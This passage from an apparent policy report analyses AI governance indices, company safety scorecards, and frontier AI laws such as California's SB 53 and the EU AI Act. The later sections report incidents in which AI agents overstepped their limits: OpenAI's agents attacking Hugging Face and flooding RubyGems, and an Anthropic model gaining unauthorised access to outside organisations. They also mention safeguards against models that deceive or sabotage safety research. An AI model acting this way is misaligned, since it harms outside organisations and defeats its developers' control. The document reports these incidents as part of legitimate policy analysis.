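A lawsuit or an audit is evidence about one company or agency. Governance indices cover dozens of countries, and company scorecards cover most of the leading developers. Whether a score measures constraint on frontier developers depends on its inputs and how its makers combine them.

### From evidence to a score

An index scores each country or company on a set of indicators, such as whether a country has a law on AI safety. It converts the evidence collected on each indicator into points, rescales the points to a common range, usually 0 to 100, gives each indicator or group of indicators a weight, and adds up the results.

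A common way to rescale uses the lowest and highest values among the countries in the index:

rescaled score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The best country then gets 100 even if it does badly by any outside standard. The alternative is to fix the ends of the scale in advance, for example at zero and the maximum possible score.

Adding up usually means taking an average. Suppose an index has three equally weighted indicators and two countries.

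| | Strategy | Law | Enforcement | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 42 |
| Country B | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 55 |

The ordinary average ranks the two countries equal because points for strategy can make up for missing points for enforcement. A's impressive documents therefore offset an agency that hardly acts. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, gives a lower result to a country with one very weak score. A's ordinary average is 60, but its geometric mean is the cube root of 90 × 80 × 10, or about 42.

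However, the geometric mean penalises any imbalance, not just weak enforcement. A country with 10 for strategy, 80 for law and 90 for enforcement would also get 42, even though companies there would be under far more pressure than companies in A. Readers need the separate scores to see the difference.

The winner depends just as much on the weights, which reflect what the index makers think is important. If enforcement counts for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each, B beats A by 67.5 to 47.5. If strategy counts for half, A beats B by 67.5 to 52.5.

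### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa publishes one of the most thoroughly documented country indices. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) explains how the index scores 135 countries and jurisdictions from a human rights perspective. Researchers in each country looked for public, verifiable evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, and several layers of reviewers checked their work.

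The index has five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. Within each dimension, government policy counts for 60%, the work of civil society organisations for 10%, and "enabling conditions" for 30%. The enabling conditions are measured with other organisations' data and mostly describe the country rather than its AI policy. They include the rule of law, the price of mobile devices and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. When Adeleke and colleagues remove one indicator at a time, removing low-carbon electricity changes the ranking most.

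The policy scores are the part closest to regulation. They cover 17 indicators, on subjects such as safety and security, impact assessments and children's rights. A country can earn up to 22 points on each indicator, 16 for its "frameworks" and 6 for government initiatives. A framework can be a law, a strategy or a guideline. The type of document is worth up to 12 of the 16 points, and four other features are worth up to one point each: broad scope, consultation, arrangements for carrying out the framework, and coverage of the topic.

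A binding document earns only one point more than a non-binding document of the same type. Each initiative earns two points, for up to three initiatives, and a workshop counts as much as an oversight body. If a country has only one framework on a subject, that framework loses half its points if it applies only to the state or only to private parties. The table applies these rules to four invented countries, each with one framework that earns all the other points available to it.

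| Record on one indicator | Framework points | Initiative points | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law on companies and government, no initiatives | 16 | 0 | 73 |
| Non-binding document (10 points for its type), three workshops | 14 | 6 | 91 |
| Binding law on companies only, no initiatives | 8 | 0 | 36 |
| Guideline for companies and government, no initiatives | 9 | 0 | 41 |

A national law that applied only to AI companies could therefore score below a nonbinding guideline. This makes some sense in an index of responsible AI, whose makers also want governments to control their own systems, but it is the wrong order for measuring constraint on developers.

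The scoring also separates adopted frameworks from drafts, but does not record whether an adopted law's duties have taken effect. This matters most for the EU's AI Act, because many of its duties had not started to apply by September 2025. The researchers accepted the act as a binding framework in the 21 member states they covered, whereas Stanford HAI's ranking leaves it out. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found 76 cases since the first edition in which a country gained an enforceable framework on a subject, and attributes 51 of them to the act.

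### Commitments, workshops and oversight bodies

The main finding of the 2026 edition is that governments promise much more than they carry out. Of the 135 governments, 128 showed some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score was about 35 out of 100, and the highest, Norway's, was 75. Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework on a subject, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South.

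"Implementation" here means that the government did something related to the framework. The most common activity was running training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had done. Only 28 had an independent oversight body, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. The number of countries with an oversight body is a better guide to constraint than the 55% figure, although such a body can do very little, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring law showed.

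Adeleke and colleagues write that the index "does not directly assess the effectiveness" of the measures it records, and it does not measure AI's effects on people's rights. Adams and colleagues say they do not assess the conduct of technology companies. None of the 38 indicators is specifically about frontier developers. Duties on these developers could raise a country's scores for safety and security, transparency or impact assessments, but so could rules for hospitals or welfare offices.

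The index penalises governments for their own misuse of AI. Researchers looked for documented cases of practices such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring, and found some in 35 countries. A country loses 4% of its score for one category of misuse and up to 10% for four or more. The Netherlands came fifth, but would have ranked first without its 10% penalty. China also lost 10%. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a government responsible for serious violations can still score fairly well, and that misuse is easier to document where the press and courts are open.

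With a 2025 decree, Peru set binding rules on 13 of the index's subjects, more than any other country in the Global South. The decree bans AI that manipulates people subliminally and requires human rights assessments for high-risk uses. In a foreword to the report, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation argues that countries like Peru lack bargaining power because they depend on technology that companies elsewhere control. A legal score doesn't measure whether a foreign frontier developer would change its models to comply or stay out of a small market.

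### Why the United States outranks China

The United States ranks 27th in the Global Index on Responsible AI, with 53.3 points, and China ranks 42nd, with 43.6. They score almost the same on AI policy, with 51.1 for the United States and 50.9 for China, so the difference in their overall ranks doesn't show that the United States governs AI more strictly.

Before penalties, the United States leads China by 8.9 points. Enabling conditions account for 7.3 points of that lead, civil society for 1.5, and AI policy for only 0.1. China leads 64 to 59 in the trust and safety dimension, which covers the subjects closest to frontier regulation.

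The American score also leaves out state law, because the researchers counted only national and federal frameworks. It excludes the record number of AI-related bills that Stanford HAI found state legislatures had passed, and SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed the day before the research period ended. The index therefore omits the laws written specifically for the leading developers in the country where most of them are based.

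China's rank is also much less certain. Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the index under other reasonable methods, and in their published ranges the United States falls between 21st and 33rd place and China between 40th and 72nd. Weights explain some of China's wider range. If policy, civil society and enabling conditions counted equally, the American score before penalties would stay at 57, but China's would fall from 48 to 44, because policy is China's strongest pillar.

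Those ranges leave out the use of geometric means. Many countries have a zero on some indicators, and a single zero makes an ordinary geometric mean zero. To soften this, the testers added 50 to every pillar score before multiplying and subtracted 50 afterwards. In the invented example above, the same adjustment would give A 53 and B 57, shrinking the gap from 13 points to 4. Even with this adjustment, geometric means moved countries more than any other change did. Adeleke and colleagues defend the ordinary average because AI governance is new and most countries' records are still patchy. That is a fair reason to be lenient, but the published ranges still understate how far a country's place depends on letting high scores offset low ones.

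### Readiness to use AI

The Government AI Readiness Index 2025, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, ranks 195 countries by how well their governments can "harness AI to benefit the public" (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). It uses 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. A corrected version in January 2026 replaced one from December that contained wrong scores and rankings.

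The United States ranks first, with a score of 88.4. Its highest scores are for public sector adoption, policy capacity and infrastructure, and Iida and colleagues credit its private companies, research institutions and computing power. These strengths make a country likely to build and use a lot of AI, but they reveal little about what its government stops anyone from doing. A country could rise in the ranking by building data centres while repealing its AI rules.

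None of the six groups is about duties on frontier developers. The closest is governance, which covers principles for protecting rights, the government's own practices, and an "adaptive environment for regulatory compliance". Resilience includes preparing for risks to national security. Under the framework, countries can also pursue the same goals through soft law, meaning guidance without legal force. That is reasonable for an index meant to suit very different political systems, but it means a country can score high on governance without any binding rules.

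China is eighth overall, up from 23rd in 2024. Oxford Insights changed the index's central question and its method between the two editions, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with Chinese policy. China scores 91 on governance, compared with 82.5 for the United States. Its score of 49 on public sector adoption, lower than Albania's, pulls down its overall result. Any index that relies on public evidence partly measures how much a government publishes, and Iida and colleagues suspect that China's true position is higher because outsiders have limited access to information about what its government is doing.

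### Alignment with democratic values

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US research and advocacy group, compares national AI policies with democratic values. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* first rated 30 countries in 2021. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) presents the sixth edition of CAIDP's ratings, which places 90 countries in five tiers based on 12 metrics.

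Four of the metrics record whether a country has endorsed a document: the OECD's AI principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and guidance on AI and privacy. Others cover whether it has put such commitments into practice, whether the public can take part in making AI policy, and whether the country has an independent AI agency and rules on algorithmic transparency. None concerns frontier developers, although an independent agency might eventually supervise them.

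Canada is in the top tier, even though its proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, never passed. Rotenberg, who founded the centre, explains that the rating reflects existing strengths, such as privacy law and rules for the government's own automated decisions.

The United States is in the third tier and China in the fourth. Rotenberg attributes the American downgrade partly to the Trump administration's withdrawal from international commitments and its repeal of President Biden's 2023 AI order. The expert grades thus reflect a change that did not show up in Stanford HAI's count of federal AI regulations.

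*States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state laws may have kept the US rating from falling further, leaving the country in the middle of an annual ranking that is apparently CAIDP's. But according to Rotenberg, the metrics depend on what national governments do, so it is unclear how much credit a state law can earn.

CAIDP also limits how far strengths can offset weaknesses. A country that shuts civil society out of AI policy cannot reach the top tier, however well it does on everything else. An index of constraint could similarly bar a country from a high rating if its rules are not in force or its regulator cannot penalise companies.

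| Index | United States | China | Closest items to duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | 27th of 135 | 42nd of 135 | Safety and security; transparency; impact assessments |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | 1st of 195 | 8th of 195 | Governance; resilience |
| CAIDP AI Index 2026 | Tier III of V | Tier IV of V | Independent agency; algorithmic transparency |

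The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a smaller project, comes closer to the subject. It rates countries' readiness on AI safety under headings that include national safety laws, safety institutes, recorded incidents and "existential safety preemption", which seems to mean preventing threats to human survival. Under that last heading it lists engagement by government and industry, but a government can be very engaged with a risk without requiring any company to reduce it.

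### Grading the companies

Three well-known scorecards rate AI developers. They cover frontier AI much more directly than the country indices do, because the graders look at what particular companies publish, promise and test.

For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on eight companies from public documents and a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts gave each company a letter grade in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud received a D−.

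No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that outperforms humans. The leading companies still got a C or C+ overall because better grades in other areas raised their averages. For someone who worries mainly about loss of control, the existential safety grade is more useful than the average.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose how they build their main model, what it can do, and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the 13 companies averaged about 40 points out of 100. IBM, which is not one of the companies training the most capable models, scored highest at 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The large frontier developers mostly scored in the middle.

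SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In a study published in December 2025, its researchers applied 65 criteria to 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what dangers they will test for and how they will respond. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%. Frameworks commonly lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear conditions for pausing development.

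Companies and other developers have objected to these ratings. When the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI published scores in July 2025, Google DeepMind responded that the scores did not reflect all of its safety work. This is a reasonable complaint about any rating based on public documents, since a company may run good tests and keep the results private. But outsiders can't give credit for unpublished work, and the company could publish more. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, criticised the first transparency index in 2023, arguing that many of the questions had little to do with transparency and suited commercial products better than openly released research models.

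The Future of Life Institute, which grades companies, wants stricter regulation, and SaferAI promotes the kind of risk management that it scores. This doesn't make their grades wrong, but a C+ shows how far a company is from their idea of good practice, which goes well beyond what any law currently requires.

The scorecards can't measure legal constraint, because a company would earn the same good grade whether a law requires the conduct, customers or staff expect it, or its managers believe in it. If the conduct is voluntary, managers could reverse the policy next year without breaking any rule. A bad grade shows that nothing forced the company to do better on the graders' criteria, but a law may still have forced it to do something they don't score.

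The transparency index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, the year the EU's duties on general-purpose models began. The researchers had changed many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not prove that the EU's rules failed. Some legal duties also require companies to give information to regulators or business customers, who need not make it public.

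Researchers could learn more about a law's effects from a scorecard if its graders kept the same criteria for several years. They could then compare companies before and after the law took effect, and compare those it covers with those it doesn't. SB 53 might allow such a test, because its heavier duties apply only to the largest developers. If their safety frameworks improved after the law took effect in January 2026 while smaller companies' did not, the law would be a plausible cause. The result would still be uncertain, because there are so few large developers and many of them are also subject to the EU's rules. Another difficulty is that every company covered by a law requiring safety frameworks will have one, so only differences in quality will be informative.

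### The case for ranking

Index makers can fairly reply to some of this criticism that the alternative is often no evidence at all. Adams and colleagues point out that debates on AI governance have relied heavily on Europe and North America, while data from Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East was fragmented or missing. Their researchers read documents in the original languages and answered the same questions for every country. A lawyer's close study of one statute is more reliable on that statute, but nobody has done such a study in 135 countries.

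They also argue that measurement puts pressure on governments. A campaigner can show a minister that neighbouring countries have an oversight body and theirs does not. Iida and colleagues report that national governments use their index as a benchmark, and invite officials to send in evidence for the next edition. But officials may do whatever raises the score with the least effort, as critics said some did with the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. Under the rules of the Global Index on Responsible AI, a government could raise its score more by holding three workshops than by making a policy legally binding. Dhar similarly warns in the foreword that when nearly every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to turn it into protection may fade.

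The third argument is that an index leaves a record. The Global Index on Responsible AI archived the web pages and documents it relied on, so a government can't easily deny later what it promised. This record is more useful than the scores for tracking change. Because the method changed between editions, Adeleke and colleagues advise against comparing overall scores from 2024 and 2026. They compare only basic facts, such as whether a framework exists and is enforceable.

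Adams and colleagues mostly avoid the scores in their own report. They explain that saying "only 55 countries" have a framework on children's rights is clearer than giving an average of 28 points, and that turning evidence into scores involves choices readers may not see. A researcher studying constraint could also work from the data behind the index, which record whether each framework is binding, whether it applies to private parties, and whether it names a body to carry it out. Those three facts could be used to pick out the national laws on safety and security that might bind AI companies. The researcher could then read each law to see whether its duties have taken effect and whether they apply to developers of frontier models.

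## Legal analysis of the laws aimed at frontier developers

Few statutes single out frontier developers, so a researcher can read them closely rather than count or score them. By early December 2026, developers had to follow only two of the four main ones: California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

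### Four laws side by side

The state columns below are based mainly on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The EU column draws on *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

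| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
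| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yearly | No |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

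In all three states, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, which California and Illinois define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

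The EU act requires providers to test their most capable models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. CSIS concludes that the act covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law. The risks it covers include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

Lawyers disagree about New York's definitions. Levi and colleagues write that the law covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing and sets the threshold for catastrophe at 100 people, while Davis Wright Tremaine treats the law's definitions as virtually identical to California's. Levi and colleagues may be describing the act before its 2026 amendments, since their figures match the bill legislators passed in June 2025.

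Illinois has the strictest checks. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain each failure. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send one to the state. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the developer can make any redactions it considers necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. But the developer must keep the full version for years, so the attorney general might still obtain it in a lawsuit.

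Illinois also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Most safety regulation sets a standard that companies must meet. SB 53 makes each large developer set its own standard and then keep to it:

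1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will look for dangerous capabilities in its models, what findings would count as serious, and what it will do about them.
2. It publishes the framework, follows it, and reviews it at least once a year.
3. If it breaks the framework, the attorney general can sue.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to report an incident. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

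SB 53 leaves the design of safety practices to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write later rules. This approach came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047. The report called it "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may lock in the wrong practices, but waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm.

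The main weakness is that the companies also decide how much to promise. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that fails a particular test, while a competitor promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both release models that fail the test, only the first has clearly broken its framework. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law sets no minimum standard and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The change would at least have to be public. Illinois's version, for example, gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify any material change.

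The fines are also small next to the revenue of the leading companies. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A company with half of that takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, about every ten minutes. Even the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for a repeat violation is about half an hour's revenue. The EU maximum for a company with $50 billion in turnover is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the SB 53 maximum. A California court could find many violations in one case, but the fine itself would be a serious cost only if it found a great many.

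### Frameworks that came before the law

At least seven large developers had published a safety framework before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

| Company | Document | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
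| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft |

SB 53's upper tier covers only about five to eight companies, and most of them, perhaps all, had a framework before the law required one.

Four of the seven documents appeared in the same month. CSIS notes that 20 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A voluntary promise with a deadline therefore seems to have produced much of what SB 53 later required. But California legislators spent much of 2024 debating SB 1047, and the EU had just enacted its AI Act, so some companies may have published frameworks partly because they expected regulation. Simply comparing companies' conduct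 before and after SB 53 would miss that effect.

SB 53 added the risk of a state lawsuit for a company that breaks its framework. It may also have changed what some frameworks contain. The three states' shared template lists ten topics a framework must address, and outside graders had found large gaps in the voluntary versions.

Large developers send California's emergency office quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. As LawAI points out, a developer has to summarise only the assessments it decides to carry out. It can therefore report less to the state by studying those risks less.

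### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

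OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

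Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

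A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before it could decide whether OpenAI broke the promise. Developers will have a good reason to write vaguely if courts accept a company's own reading of unclear text. Reading unclear text against the company that wrote it would give developers a reason to be precise, although they could also respond by promising less.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding on the complaint had appeared by early December. Still, SB 53 made legal compliance the issue in a dispute that would once have been about a company's reputation, and OpenAI had to address whether it had complied with the law.

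### An incident below the reporting threshold

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a much harder test of SB 53, because it came close to the loss of control that frontier laws are supposed to address. But California officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

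LawAI explains why an incident like this can fall outside the law. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a developer can't judge with much confidence.

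The compute threshold leaves another possible gap. SB 53 requires reports only on frontier models, and it is not publicly known whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack took more than 10^26 operations to train. As training methods improve, developers will probably be able to build equally capable models with less compute. Those models could fall below the threshold even though they are more dangerous than the ones legislators had in mind.

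OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, and became the first major AI company to request changes to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

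OpenAI's definition covers the Hugging Face attack, but it does not seem to cover a thief who copies a model's weights, or a model that deceives its developer without affecting another organisation. LawAI proposes making such events reportable whether or not anyone suffers harm, and extending the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models, including those below the compute threshold. It would also give the state emergency office power to demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved, and publish its findings. At present, a developer can satisfy the law with a short description of what happened, and the office has no specific power to require a follow-up.

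Officials cannot correct the definition without the legislature. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators removed the attorney general's rulemaking power from the final bill. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature amend the law. Newsom responded with Executive Order N-9-26, which directs state agencies to recommend amendments, including a new definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control.

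*California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta said on 30 September that his office was looking "very closely" at the two companies and called the work a top priority. Bonta's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relied on older, general laws, although he is the only official who can enforce SB 53. The state could still sue under SB 53 if investigators found that OpenAI had broken its own framework. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or fine under the act was publicly known.

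### Real constraint or existing practice

Supporters of SB 53 argue that its value comes from regular disclosure more than from any single penalty. Brookings describes the yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop, and says the catastrophic-risk standard creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, an argument that opponents of heavy regulation might accept.

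Singer and colleagues also call SB 53 a critical first step, but they say California still needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller reports on serious incidents, and a plan for AI systems that automate AI research. They add that much depends on how the state carries out the law, including which companies it covers and how detailed their frameworks must be. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's emergency office, all of which have a direct interest in these decisions. The report discloses these moves. Its authors are closer to the law than outside reviewers would be, though that is no reason to dismiss the report.

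Critics think the states have mostly written existing practice into law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. CSIS, which is more favourable to these laws, reached a similar conclusion about their content after comparing nine bills, laws and voluntary frameworks. It found that the stricter state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had passed.

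Lawmakers have dropped several of the stricter duties proposed for frontier developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan does. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York did the same with the RAISE Act. In 2025 ARI praised the RAISE Act for going beyond SB 53, because it would have required reasonable safeguards and stopped developers from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. After New York rewrote the act on California's model, DLA Piper described all three state laws as focusing on transparency and reporting rather than on limits to development or release.

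The critics have the better evidence on the duty to have a framework, because the leading companies already had one. The supporters' case depends more on what happens when keeping a promise puts a company at a commercial disadvantage. A company that wants to release a model before a competitor does now has a legal reason not to skip a test it promised to run. Researchers could check this by comparing successive versions of each framework. If companies keep specific, demanding commitments for several years under commercial pressure, the law may be one cause. If the commitments become vaguer soon after the state begins to enforce them, ARI's objection will look much stronger.

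The first year is weaker support for Brookings' feedback loop. The reporting duty did not cover the year's best-known incident, which the public learned of because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The public gets only an annual summary, so the state may have received some confidential reports, and the system may be working better than outsiders can see.

### The European Commission's first four months

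The EU's rules for systemic-risk models depend less on what each company promises. Providers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts helped to write. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the act's requirements in some other way.

Companies had these duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them, starting on 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models and demand access to them (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The office also opened channels for reports from whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build products on other companies'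 models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients, and says that some requests concerned safety and others copyright and transparency. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and saw the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

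*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the act "fully enforced" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since no fine, restriction or recall of a general-purpose model under the act had become public by early December. The office also had limited capacity to examine models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

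In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient.

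This comes closer to a binding constraint than any other enforcement so far under laws written for frontier developers, because officials demanded more than the companies had offered. Answering questions doesn't by itself change how a company trains or tests models, but the answers could give the Commission grounds for an evaluation or an order, both of which it has the power to impose.

It is less clear that the act covers these incidents. Legislators defined "serious incident" before they added the rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers seem to read "property" in this context as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines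 add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts.

The act's focus on models available in the EU also means that a future incident involving only internal models might not be reportable. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way, and LawAI argues that its involvement probably brought the whole incident within the reporting duty.

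OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to 高. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the office after publishing the post. Either way, what companies report to the EU has so far depended partly on how broadly they interpret their duty to report.

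### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal statute like these, although members of Congress have proposed several. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would combine transparency duties similar to SB 53's with audits by private organisations. According to LawAI, the draft would put the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of both and authorise $100 million a year for the centre. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* attributes the draft to Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

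A federal standard could replace parts of the state laws even without overriding them. California's emergency office can recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. Illinois has a similar provision, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the federal standard would also have to require outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

Three later proposals would go further than any of the state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December 2026.

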